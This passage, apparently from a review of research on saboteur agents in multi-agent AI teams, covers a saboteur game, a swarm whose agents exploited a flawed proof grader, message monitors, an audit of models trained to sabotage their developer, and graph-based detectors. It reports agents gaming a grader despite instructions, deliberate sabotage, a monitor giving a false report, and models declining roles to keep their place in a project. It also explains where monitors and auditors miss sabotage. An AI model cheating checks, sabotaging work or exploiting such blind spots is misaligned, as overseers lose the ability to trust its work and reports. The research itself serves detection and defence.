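| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | +2.1 |

Teams with a Disruptor or a Misallocator did better, and the Reneger teams hardly changed. But teams with no planted agent lost 3 of their 8 soups. Judging by their chat logs, this was probably because the cooks mistook ordinary delays for someone's failure and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the cook that wrote it and the cook that had to respond, though many of the delays would have resolved without intervention.

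Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common saboteurs are. Let p be the share of teams that contain one, g the number of soups that extra vigilance gains in those teams, and c the number that it costs in the others. Vigilance pays on average only if

p × g > (1 − p) × c

or equivalently

p > c / (c + g)

With the Disruptor, c is 3.0 and g is 2.1, so the stricter instructions would raise total output only if more than 3.0 / 5.1, or about 59%, of all teams contained a Disruptor. For the Misallocator, the threshold is 67%. These thresholds are calculated with lost soups as the only harm. If a saboteur could do something much worse than slow down the kitchen, extra vigilance would be worthwhile even if far fewer teams contained one.

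The exact numbers may be wrong. Elsewhere, the study gives averages for lower vigilance of 7.4, 6.0, 6.3 and 4.7 soups, which don't match this table. It also describes the vigilance comparison as covering all three kitchens, but counts only 30 pairs of episodes for each version of Player 2, where three kitchens would give 90. If the higher-vigilance averages do cover all three kitchens, the fair comparison for the Disruptor is 4.7 soups against 4.8, and the benefit almost disappears. Honest teams would still lose about a third of their output (7.4 against 5.0).

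Oddly, the table also shows that at the higher level of vigilance, teams with a Reneger or a Misallocator served more soup than teams in which everyone was honest. Needless corrections can explain why the honest teams got worse, but not why adding a bad cook would help a team serve more soup.

The stricter instructions also listed, as possible causes of trouble, the three kinds of misbehaviour the researchers had planted: taking over others' roles, saying one thing and doing another, and placing items inefficiently. Some of the gain may therefore come from this hint rather than extra vigilance, and a team facing an unfamiliar kind of sabotage might gain less.

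Other work supports the general idea that vigilance has drawbacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the finding that stronger controls and monitoring reduce harm but also make teams less efficient. Instructions to challenge one another helped Huang and colleagues' coding team recover, but that team worked in turns and could stop to check a message. An experiment that varies how suspicious teammates are also needs runs without the planted agent at every level of suspicion, or it will measure only the benefits.

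### A saboteur game among twelve agents

Suspicion wastes time, and teams that can remove a member may remove the wrong one.

Twelve agents had that power in a game that AI Village ran in March 2026. AI Village is a public project in which agents based on different models share a group chat and each have their own computer. The twelve had to build a browser-based role-playing game. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip "Easter eggs", meaning any recognisable reference to an egg, into the game without the others noticing.

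AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the full rules. The group could hold up to four meetings a day. To call one, an agent needed three others to agree, and the group then had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote. The agent with the most votes left for the rest of the day, unless there was a tie. The agents revealed their roles only at a debriefing shortly before the end of the day.

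With twelve dice, the expected number of saboteurs is two a day. On about 11% of days, nobody would roll a 1, and any expulsion would be a mistake. The agents knew the odds, so unlike the usual unsuspecting teammates, they had good reason to expect a saboteur on most days.

The clearest mistake was voting out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. Technical problems had made it quiet on the first day, which aroused suspicion. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to find the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The others voted GPT-5 out unanimously, and GPT-5 apologised. AI Village also reports that weaker models' clumsiness could look like deliberate sabotage to the stronger ones.

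The teammates did catch real saboteurs. They built a scanner that searched new code for egg-related words, and they required two reviewers for each change. When Claude Opus 4.5 added an omelette to the game's list of foods, the scanner flagged the change and the team voted Opus out within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even easier to catch because it announced its plan in the group chat.

Two saboteurs escaped notice, each after an earlier attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a phoenix, which hatches from an egg but was not on the scanner's list. Claude Opus 4.6 drew an egg shape on the screen without using any suspicious word. The team repeatedly congratulated itself that day on a perfect defence, until Opus 4.6 revealed the egg at the debriefing. Opus 4.6 had also made 13 legitimate changes that day, so a good work record did not rule out sabotage.

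A detection rate is hard to calculate because some agents assigned to sabotage didn't do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined the role because it risked losing its place in the project, and it described the decision as ethical. Sonnet 4.5 followed its example the next day, although both played the role later. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage, but AI Village lists it among the saboteurs that the others caught, and it isn't clear what catching an agent means if it hasn't done anything wrong.

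According to AI Digest, only two eggs got past the team in more than 300 proposed changes over nine days. That count comes from a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two successful saboteurs. The game has no clean runs for comparison, and random selection gave some models several turns as saboteur and others none. It is best read as a set of examples, which show that agents can unanimously blame an innocent teammate but not how often they would.

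### When the majority does not need to notice

A team can also withstand a saboteur without suspecting anyone. In *Evaluating Collaborative AI Performance Subject to Sabotage*, Osimi and Khoriaty set out to study software teams, but technical problems kept them from using a realistic programming benchmark, so they used multiple-choice questions. These came mainly from school science, with a smaller set about common programming bugs. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o mini, an older model.

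Each agent gave its reasoning and answer in turn, for two rounds, and the most popular answer won. The saboteurs argued for wrong answers. Honest agents always outnumbered saboteurs by one, from two against one to seven against six. Two honest agents without a saboteur scored 92% on the science questions. With saboteurs present, the teams lost at most about 6 percentage points.

Voting alone would produce roughly this result. A single agent answered 90% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, two honest agents would outvote one saboteur on 81% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated, as in the earlier example of a three-member team, and on 90% if they always failed on the same questions. Teams could therefore have reached the observed scores of 86% or more without any member noticing the saboteur, and the study did not measure whether any did.

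Some of the saboteurs were also bad at sabotage. The researchers expected a team of three saboteurs and no honest agents to get fewer than 8% of answers right, but it got 20.3% right, not far below the 25% that guessing would produce. The saboteurs often argued for different wrong answers, and some chose the right one despite their instructions. A more capable saboteur might do more damage to the same team.

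The cases where saboteurs succeeded reveal more about how teammates respond. Sometimes an honest agent repeated the saboteur's answer without reasoning of its own. Sometimes it voted in the wrong format, so its vote didn't count. In one case, a saboteur openly stated that it wanted the team to get the answer wrong, and the others rejected the option it proposed. That option may have been right, so noticing the saboteur may have left them worse off. Osimi and Khoriaty also wrote instructions warning honest agents about a possible spy, but they don't report accuracy separately for teams given this warning, so the study provides little evidence on whether vigilance helps.

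### One hundred agents and an unplanned cheat

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which agents would misbehave or left the choice to chance. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which The Indian Express dates to 3 September 2026, offers a comparison in which no agent was assigned to misbehave.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that researchers wanted to see how a group of 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro would work together. They asked the agents to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that automatically received every accepted proof. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected.

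In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. An agent could make a hard problem trivial by changing the meaning of the symbols in its statement without changing the wording. The grader accepted these proofs and put them in the library, where other agents found them and worked out the trick. Agents also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

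Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the 100 agents:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 cheated and 24 (63%) became whistleblowers, objecting to it although nobody had asked them to look for cheating. The other 62 agents never noticed the trick because the problems ran out while they were still working on genuine proofs.

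Incentives help to explain why some honest agents began cheating. The first accepted answer closed a problem for everyone else, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the credit to a cheater. One of these agents decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because it had seen others cheat without punishment. This fits Vaid's finding that agents copy a cheat much more readily once the system has accepted it.

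The same incentives may have encouraged whistleblowing. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) reports that an agent called prover-beta examined the library after losing a difficult problem. It found the fraudulent proofs, warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped work until someone restored the rules. In a team whose members share all the credit, an agent would have less reason to examine a colleague's success.

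The whistleblowers were good at diagnosis, which the cooks had found difficult. An agent called prover-rho reproduced the flaw in its own test, declined to use it, and posted a public warning. Several others proposed specific repairs to the grader, such as checking that the proved statement still meant what the organisers had intended. The whistleblowers had a large advantage over the cooks, because the fraudulent proofs stayed in the library and anyone could run them again. The cooks had much weaker evidence, such as a misplaced tomato, and the kitchen kept running while they examined it.

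Yet the diagnosis led to no recovery. Kumari explains that the agents could not remove a fraudulent proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run. According to Clark, some of the cheaters also reported the flaw, so filing a report did not prove that an agent had behaved well.

The numbers come from one group of agents with one flawed grader. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes it less likely to be a fluke, but all the agents ran on the same model. At least one whistleblower also suspected it was in an alignment test, which may have made it more willing to report. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a planted first cheater and compare groups with different powers to respond.

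The DeepMind researchers propose that agents communicate through channels people can monitor, and that offenders face graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. They don't recommend cutting off communication between agents, because the channels that spread the trick also allowed others to expose it.

The AI Village game shows the risk of letting agents expel a teammate, since its agents expelled GPT-5 based on a pattern in blank spaces. The DeepMind whistleblowers could point to fraudulent proofs that anyone could check. A rule that allowed sanctions only when another agent or a separate program could reproduce the evidence would have let the whistleblowers act against the cheaters, and it would probably have protected GPT-5. It would be less effective against the Disruptor, whose individual moves all look normal.

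## Monitors that read the team's messages and actions

The cooks had to look out for trouble while making soup. A monitor has no other job, and it can often read messages that no single teammate receives. Researchers settle four things before it starts:

- What it sees. This may be only the messages, or also the agents' actions, such as the files they change. Some monitors can read an agent's private reasoning as well, meaning the notes a model writes to itself before it acts.
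- What it knows. Researchers may tell it the task, the right answer, the kinds of harm to look for, or how many agents are hostile.
- When it looks. A monitor that checks each message before delivery can stop it, but the team has to wait. If it reads copies of the messages instead, it causes no delay but reacts late. After the run it has the most evidence, but can't prevent anything.
- What it returns. It can raise an alarm, name an agent or correct a message.

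In the shop example, a monitor that has the shop's request can correct the planted coder's program without blaming anyone. The monitor would probably need the coder's private reasoning or a record of the coder's other work to judge whether the error was deliberate.

The monitors described here read what the agents write and do, whereas some other detectors learn from the pattern of who writes to whom.

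### Correcting messages before they arrive

Two defences helped Huang and colleagues' coding team recover most of its lost score. The Challenger is an added instruction for every agent to decide, before starting its own work, whether the message it has received comes from a hostile agent. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads it along with the conversation so far, and rewrites it if it seems to contain deliberate errors.

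Huang and colleagues tested each defence separately and then both together. The scores are percentages of programming problems solved:

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder with corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Against the rewritten role, the Challenger and Inspector together recover 96.4% of the loss, as mentioned earlier. By the same calculation, the Challenger alone recovers 83% and the Inspector alone 95%. Against corrupted messages, the Challenger recovers more than the Inspector, 88% compared with 76%. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which defence suits which fault.

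They explain the Challenger's success by noting that all the agents run on the same model. The tester can usually spot the coder's mistakes, but an agent instructed only to do its own job may not act on a problem it finds. On this reading, much of the damage in the undefended team happened because nobody had asked the agents to look for mistakes.

These figures measure how well the defences restored the team's performance, not how often they detected bad messages. The agents label messages as safe or unsafe, and the Inspector either rewrites a message or passes it. The researchers knew which agent they had corrupted, so they could have used these verdicts to calculate recall and a false-positive rate, but they reported team scores instead.

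The defended teams were also warned about a hostile agent. The Challenger's instructions state as a fact that one has joined the team, and the Inspector's say that there may be one. Huang and colleagues give only one version of each, so the agents in the clean runs presumably received the same warning, even though it was false for them. It did little harm, as the largest drop in a clean run was 1.6 points, or about three problems out of 164.

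### Judging one message at a time

Researchers can score a monitor's verdicts more easily if they give it messages they have already labelled. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a monitor they call a Sentinel. It reads the messages in a shared conversation and sends alerts to a coordinator, which can isolate the agent responsible.

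A language model wrote the test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The harmless ones included tricky cases, such as authorised data exports and discussions that quoted an attack. The Sentinel used a small model, Gemma 4 12B, to rate each message from 0 to 1 on five kinds of risk, and raised an alert if any rating reached a threshold fixed in advance.

| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
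| Sending out private data | 100 of 100 |
| Misusing a tool | 47 of 50 |
| Posing as someone else | 44 of 50 |
| Prompt injection (text that tries to take control of the agent reading it) | 160 of 200 |
| False or unsupported claims, and requests meant to provoke them | 68 of 100 |
| All attacks | 419 of 500 |

The Sentinel caught 84% of attacks and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It did worst on false claims, the attacks most like a faulty agent's output. It had no source to check them against, so it had to rely on what the model already knew. It caught all 180 attacks that Gosmar and Dahl had designed to be easy but only 93 of the 135 hard ones.

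The Sentinel was better at detecting attacks than at identifying their type. Of the 50 messages in which an agent posed as someone else, it caught 44 but classified only 8 correctly, mostly mistaking the others for prompt injection. A coordinator that used the attack type to choose among responses, such as cancelling a stolen password, would often have chosen the wrong one.

Adding a second detector did not always help. Four simple text patterns, which look for phrases typical of attacks, caught 130 attacks on their own, all of them easy. Gemma had already caught all 130, so adding the patterns to it caught no more attacks and produced 27 more false alarms. With a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, adding the patterns and a check on the sender's behaviour raised the number of attacks caught from 217 to 276, but also raised false alarms from 11 to 58.

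Qwen caught 43% of attacks and Gemma caught 84%, but most of this gap arises because the two monitors used the same thresholds and Qwen tended to give the same attacks lower scores. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose lower thresholds and tested them on the other half. Qwen's recall there rose from 40% to 69%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%.

Where such a monitor can be placed depends on its speed. On a laptop, Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message, which is acceptable if the monitor reads copies of the messages but would delay a team that had to wait for each verdict. Matching the text patterns took well under a millisecond.

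These results apply to messages rather than teams, since no agents were working on a task and almost every conversation in the test set was a single message. This kind of monitor would have very little to detect in a saboteur like the Disruptor in the kitchen, whose individual moves look normal.

False alarms also add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 11.4% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a clean run of 20 messages has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. A per-message false-positive rate therefore can't be compared directly with a per-run rate.

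In a separate test, Gosmar and Dahl ran a simple program on 100 longer conversations to look for suspicious patterns, such as bursts of messages and repeated requests. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones. In all 25, someone had a good reason to repeat a question. In the kitchen, honest cooks kept asking for the same tomatoes, so a program like this might well have flagged them instead of the Disruptor.

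### Judging several rounds together

A language model that reads several rounds at once can look for patterns in an agent's behaviour without relying on simple counts. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested this on records of 25 teams playing 25 rounds of a trivia game. Each team had three people and an AI assistant, which suggested answers but never joined the chat. The people decided how much weight to give each team member's opinion.

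The assistant was helpful for the first 10 rounds and hostile for the other 15. It attacked in only 260 of the 375 hostile rounds in total, because it had learned to win trust with good answers and then exploit that trust.

A language model acting as overseer read the records afterwards and had to decide whether the assistant was helpful or malicious. It saw the chat, everyone's answers and the weights, but not the trivia questions or the wording of the possible answers. The assistant was malicious in half of the 10-round and 5-round samples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

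| Overseer | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (without written reasoning) |
| GPT-4.1-mini after extra training | Not reported | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | Not reported |

These are older models, so the accuracy figures are likely to become outdated quickly. A more informative result is that, when shown only one round, every model without extra training called the assistant helpful every time, giving 0% recall and a 0% false-positive rate.

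Musaffar and colleagues call this a benign bias and compare it to models' tendency to agree too readily with people. Their instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told the overseer that people can be too quick to distrust an AI, and that a helpful assistant sometimes gives wrong answers, especially to hard questions. Both statements are reasonable, but they give an overseer that sees one wrong answer good grounds to call it an honest mistake.

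Training GPT-4.1-mini on just 50 rounds, half of them hostile, removed the bias. The model then caught every attack, with a false-positive rate of 17.8% per round. To reduce false alarms, the researchers counted the assistant as malicious only after the overseer had flagged several rounds. Accuracy was highest, at about 78%, when they required three flags.

Waiting for three flags before raising the alarm makes a false alarm less likely. If false positives are independent, an honest assistant has an 86% chance of at least one flag in ten rounds, but only a 26% chance of three or more. However, waiting also lets a saboteur attack at least twice before the alarm goes off.

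It is unclear whether the overseer could see the correct answers. Musaffar and colleagues write that it could not, but the correct answer appears both in their description of its input and in the instructions they print. If it did have the answers, it could have caught every deliberate wrong answer by flagging all wrong answers, and its false alarms would have been the assistant's honest mistakes. The researchers say that simple rules do not easily identify the hostile behaviour, but comparing the overseer with this rule would show whether it was distinguishing deliberate errors from honest ones or just flagging wrong answers.

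More information didn't always improve accuracy. When the researchers withheld the difficulty of the questions and the weights that people gave each other, o3 became less accurate in the 10-round test, but the other three models became more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about chance to clearly above it.

The experiment also had no clean teams, because the assistant was helpful early and hostile late in every game. An overseer could therefore have responded to anything that changes as a game goes on, such as players becoming more certain about whom to trust. Records of games in which the assistant stayed helpful for all 25 rounds would rule this out.

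### Naming the culprit from a complete record

In both studies, the monitor only had to detect whether something was wrong. An auditor that reads the whole record after a run can also try to identify the agent responsible, if the record is reliable.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams that have no leader. Each agent does what it can of a task, then chooses another agent to take over the rest. The agents may belong to different owners, and none of them sees the whole plan. The researchers gave teams of four puzzles to solve, with the clues divided among the members. They made one randomly chosen member a saboteur with one of three aims: to produce a wrong answer, waste time and money, or extract private information from the others.

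The agents choose who works next, so the saboteur sometimes never received the task. In teams running on GPT-6.1-sol, it took part in 63% to 74% of runs, depending on the type of attack. Laws and colleagues calculated the damage only from runs in which it took part, a form of manipulation check.

Every agent signs its messages and includes a hash of the previous message. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing the text almost certainly changes the code, so an agent can't secretly alter or remove an earlier message. These signed messages are a practical version of the unforgeable messages in the Byzantine generals problem. A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that its contents are true.

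The auditor first uses a program to check the signatures and hashes. If these are valid, a language model reads a summary of each step, which covers the work the agent received, what it did, its result and what it passed on. The model must then name one agent.

Across 13 types of attack, the culprit was among the agents blamed 98% of the time, and precision was 83%. Precision here is 50% when the auditor blames two agents and one is the culprit. This was the result for four types of attack that broke the signing rules, because a failed check could mean either that the sender sent a bad message or that the receiver is lying about it. For the other nine types, the language model named the right agent 97% of the time on average. A random choice among four agents would be right 25% of the time, or more often if some had not taken part.

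The auditor's instructions made a large difference. Laws and colleagues compared three versions on seven types of attack. The simplest, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' study of failure logs, asked which agent had made the mistake that led to the wrong solution. The next told the auditor that exactly one agent was hostile and described its three possible aims. The most detailed also listed specific attacks.

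| What the saboteur does | Asked who made the mistake | Told of a hostile agent and its aims | Also given a list of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Has another agent give a wrong answer | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 49% | 83% | 88% |
| Always hands work to the least capable agent | 30% | 92% | 92% |
| Keeps a task going round in circles | 94% | 100% | 100% |
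| Extracts one agent's stored memories | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Extracts every agent's stored memories | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 64% | 96% | 97% |

Detection improved most for the saboteur that extracts one agent's memories. Such a saboteur may do its share of the puzzle correctly, so an auditor looking for a mistake has no reason to name it. Once the auditor was told that stealing information was a possible aim, it named the right agent every time. The list of attacks added little, which suggests that a monitor needs to be told what kinds of harm to look for but not exactly how a saboteur will cause them.

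The comparison is imperfect because the simplest version also left out the running count of steps and the total time, which may have made wasteful delegation harder to recognise. But this difference can't easily explain the improvement in catching memory theft, where the evidence is in the messages themselves.

False intermediate results remained the hardest attack to trace, even with the list. They also look the most like the work of an honest but faulty agent. If an agent passes on one wrong fact and otherwise behaves normally, an auditor looking for bad intent has little evidence to use.

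Every record in this test contained a saboteur, and the auditor had to name an agent even if none looked guilty. Laws and colleagues reason that users would call the auditor only after something had gone wrong. But a wrong answer or a high bill can also have an innocent cause, and the auditor, as designed, would then accuse an innocent agent every time. The test had no clean runs, so the auditor's score doesn't account for these false accusations.

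### Auditing a model before it joins a team

A monitor can also examine a model before deployment. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's blind audit, mentioned earlier, of three saboteurs and two benign models. The company uses its Claude models to help develop later ones, and the researchers wanted to know whether its usual checks would catch a model sabotaging this work.

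They made the saboteurs by training a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples written by a model with secret instructions to sabotage Anthropic, after removing those instructions from the examples. The instructions used to produce the examples called for subtle sabotage for two of the saboteurs and as much damage as possible for the third.

An automated auditing agent then tested the five models in invented situations, such as repairing a broken safety monitor, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. It scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a summary report on each model. The human auditor had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

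Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts but left it out of its overall reports, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

An average can hide sabotage. Suppose 1% of a model's transcripts contain obvious sabotage and score 10, while the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, compared with 2.00 for a model that never sabotages. Sorting the transcripts by score would put the sabotage at the top. The human auditor did essentially this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A team monitor that averages suspicion scores over a long run could likewise miss a saboteur.

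The automated auditor's results also depended on which benign models the saboteurs were compared with. The benign models had also received special training, which made them behave more erratically than the public version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. One of them gave a false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the public version.

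Besides the saboteurs' openness, two things made the audit easier than a real one might be. The auditing agent could read the models' private reasoning, where one saboteur wrote of its "hidden goal" to sabotage the company. The agent could also write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue, which sometimes drew out an admission, though Treutlein and colleagues warn that this may not work on saboteurs that arise in other ways. But the result doesn't depend on such admissions, because the human auditor also found acts of sabotage by all three models. A model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake would be much harder to catch, since an auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks.

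The audit tested models individually, so there were no teammates to repair the damage, copy it or be blamed for it. The auditor could also test a suspect model in hundreds of situations designed to elicit misbehavior. A monitor watching a team usually sees a single run, in which the saboteur may act only once.

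## Detectors that use the pattern of who talks to whom

The text of a false claim often doesn't show whether the sender invented it or picked it up from a teammate. A record of who wrote to whom can help, because a claim can spread only along the team's links. Some detectors therefore use the pattern of links as well as the messages. These detectors are small trained models, so they need much less computation than an extra language-model agent that reads everything.

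### From messages to a suspicion score

Most of these detectors follow the same steps:

1. An embedding model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Each agent becomes a node that carries its list.
2. Each communication channel becomes an edge between two nodes. In some detectors, the edges also carry numbers that summarise the messages sent along them.
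3. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. Each further layer of the network takes in agents one link further away.
4. The detector gives each agent a suspicion score.
5. The system cuts off the agents with high scores, replaces them or corrects their messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, calculate the score as a probability:

p = σ(f(h)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

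Here h is the agent's list of numbers after step 3, f is a function learned in training that turns the list into a single number, and σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, five agents are arranged in a ring, and each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. For each agent, x measures how far its message departs from the task, from 0 to 1, and m is the average of its neighbours' x values. Training has produced the suspicion score z = 8x − 4m − 3, which is higher when an agent's own message is odd but lower if its neighbours' messages are odd too. Agent C is the planted agent, and D has believed C's claim and repeated part of it.

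| Agent | x | m | z | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.55 | −3.6 | 0.03 |
| C (planted) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| D (misled by C) | 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only C. If D had sent the same message but both its neighbours had values of 0.2, D's score would have been 0.73 and the detector would have flagged it. D isn't flagged because its link to C explains its odd message. But cutting off C doesn't stop D from repeating the claim to E.

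### Training on labelled attackers

G-Safeguard learns from conversations in which researchers labelled the planted agents. After each round, it scores every agent and removes the outgoing links of those it flags, so they can still receive messages but can't send them.

Wang and colleagues planted several kinds of agent. Some argued for an assigned wrong answer on multiple-choice questions or contradicted their teammates on mathematics problems. Others relied on false records in their memory or passed on a harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agents in each team were connected in a chain, tree, star or random graph.

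The study's attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it includes honest mistakes. On common-sense questions, between 20% and 29% of agents in random graphs already counted as successful attacks before any discussion. Even a perfect defence would therefore probably not reduce the rate to zero.

| Model (random graphs) | Common-sense questions: first replies | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard | Tool attacks: no defence | Tool attacks: G-Safeguard |
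|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 44.1% | 21.6% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 53.6% | 36.8% | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.6% | 41.1% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 26.7% |

For most models, G-Safeguard kept the error rate on the common-sense questions close to its starting level, so it stopped most of the spread. Wang and colleagues trained it only on GPT-4o-mini conversations, so the results test whether it transfers to other models, although all five models are now old.

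The tool attack results are a reason for caution about that transfer, because with Claude 3.5 Haiku these attacks succeeded more often when G-Safeguard was used than when it wasn't, in all four topologies. The detector may have cut off honest agents whose warnings would have helped, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

The study reports that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in teams with varied roles, and usually over 75% with false memories. It doesn't report AUROC or recall, and accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. In a team of eight with three planted agents, a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 62.5% of the agents correctly.

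### Training on clean conversations

Labelled examples of attackers are scarce outside experiments. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, a detector that trains only on conversations without attackers. It averages the numbers that represent each agent to find the conversation's theme, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme. During training, it learns to match agents to the theme of their own conversation rather than that of another.

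XG-Guard examines whole messages and also scores individual words, because a harmful instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise normal reply. The word scores also serve as an explanation of why it flagged an agent. In the published examples, they highlight phrases that ask for personal details or press other agents to accept a claim, but sometimes also punctuation marks.

The researchers compared it with G-Safeguard and with BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also needs no labelled attackers. The AI teams ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each range below covers teams connected as a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph.

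| Plant | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, XG-Guard | AUROC, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common-sense questions | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Wrong answers, exam questions | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Contradiction, mathematics | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Tool attacks | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| False memories, open questions | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
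| False memories, common-sense questions | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |

XG-Guard scored 0.871 in the chain and 0.898 in the tree on common-sense questions, although Pan and colleagues write that it exceeds 0.90 in every setting. It still comes close to G-Safeguard without using any labelled attackers.

Ranking suspect agents more accurately did not always reduce the damage further. On common-sense questions in random graphs, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.91 and BlindGuard had 0.75. Yet attack success after three rounds was 25% with either detector, compared with 38% without a defence. Both detectors had to flag exactly three agents in every run, so they would cut off three normal agents in a run with no attackers.

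The results for task accuracy were similar to those for attack success. Under the false-memory attack on common-sense questions, accuracy fell as the discussion went on, but teams with XG-Guard stayed more accurate than teams with the other detectors trained without labels.

### Honest agents that spread the damage

Cutting off the planted agent leaves in place the teammates it has already convinced. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call these teammates infected. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who damaged messages in transit.) An infected agent is an honest one whose first reply was sound but whose later reply serves the attack.

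To measure how much infected agents matter, the researchers let the planted agents act for one round and then stopped them. After three rounds, attack success was higher when the infected agents stayed active than when the defence treated both groups, by 11 points with false memories and 30 points with tool attacks.

INFA-Guard gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. It uses the agent's latest reply, the change since the previous reply and the average of all its replies. It also applies the rule that an infected agent must have caught the false claim from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard either clears the agent or checks its neighbours for a missed attacker.

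INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and has GPT-4o rewrite an infected agent's reply. This keeps the team's links intact, so honest agents can still use them to share useful information.

The table gives the share of questions that random-graph teams answered correctly by majority vote after three rounds. The Inspector is the message-correcting agent from Huang and colleagues' study, here running on GPT-4o.

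| Task and team model | No defence | Inspector | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Common-sense questions, Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 21.7% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 62.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-235B | 38.3% | 44.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| False memories, GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
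| False memories, Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% |

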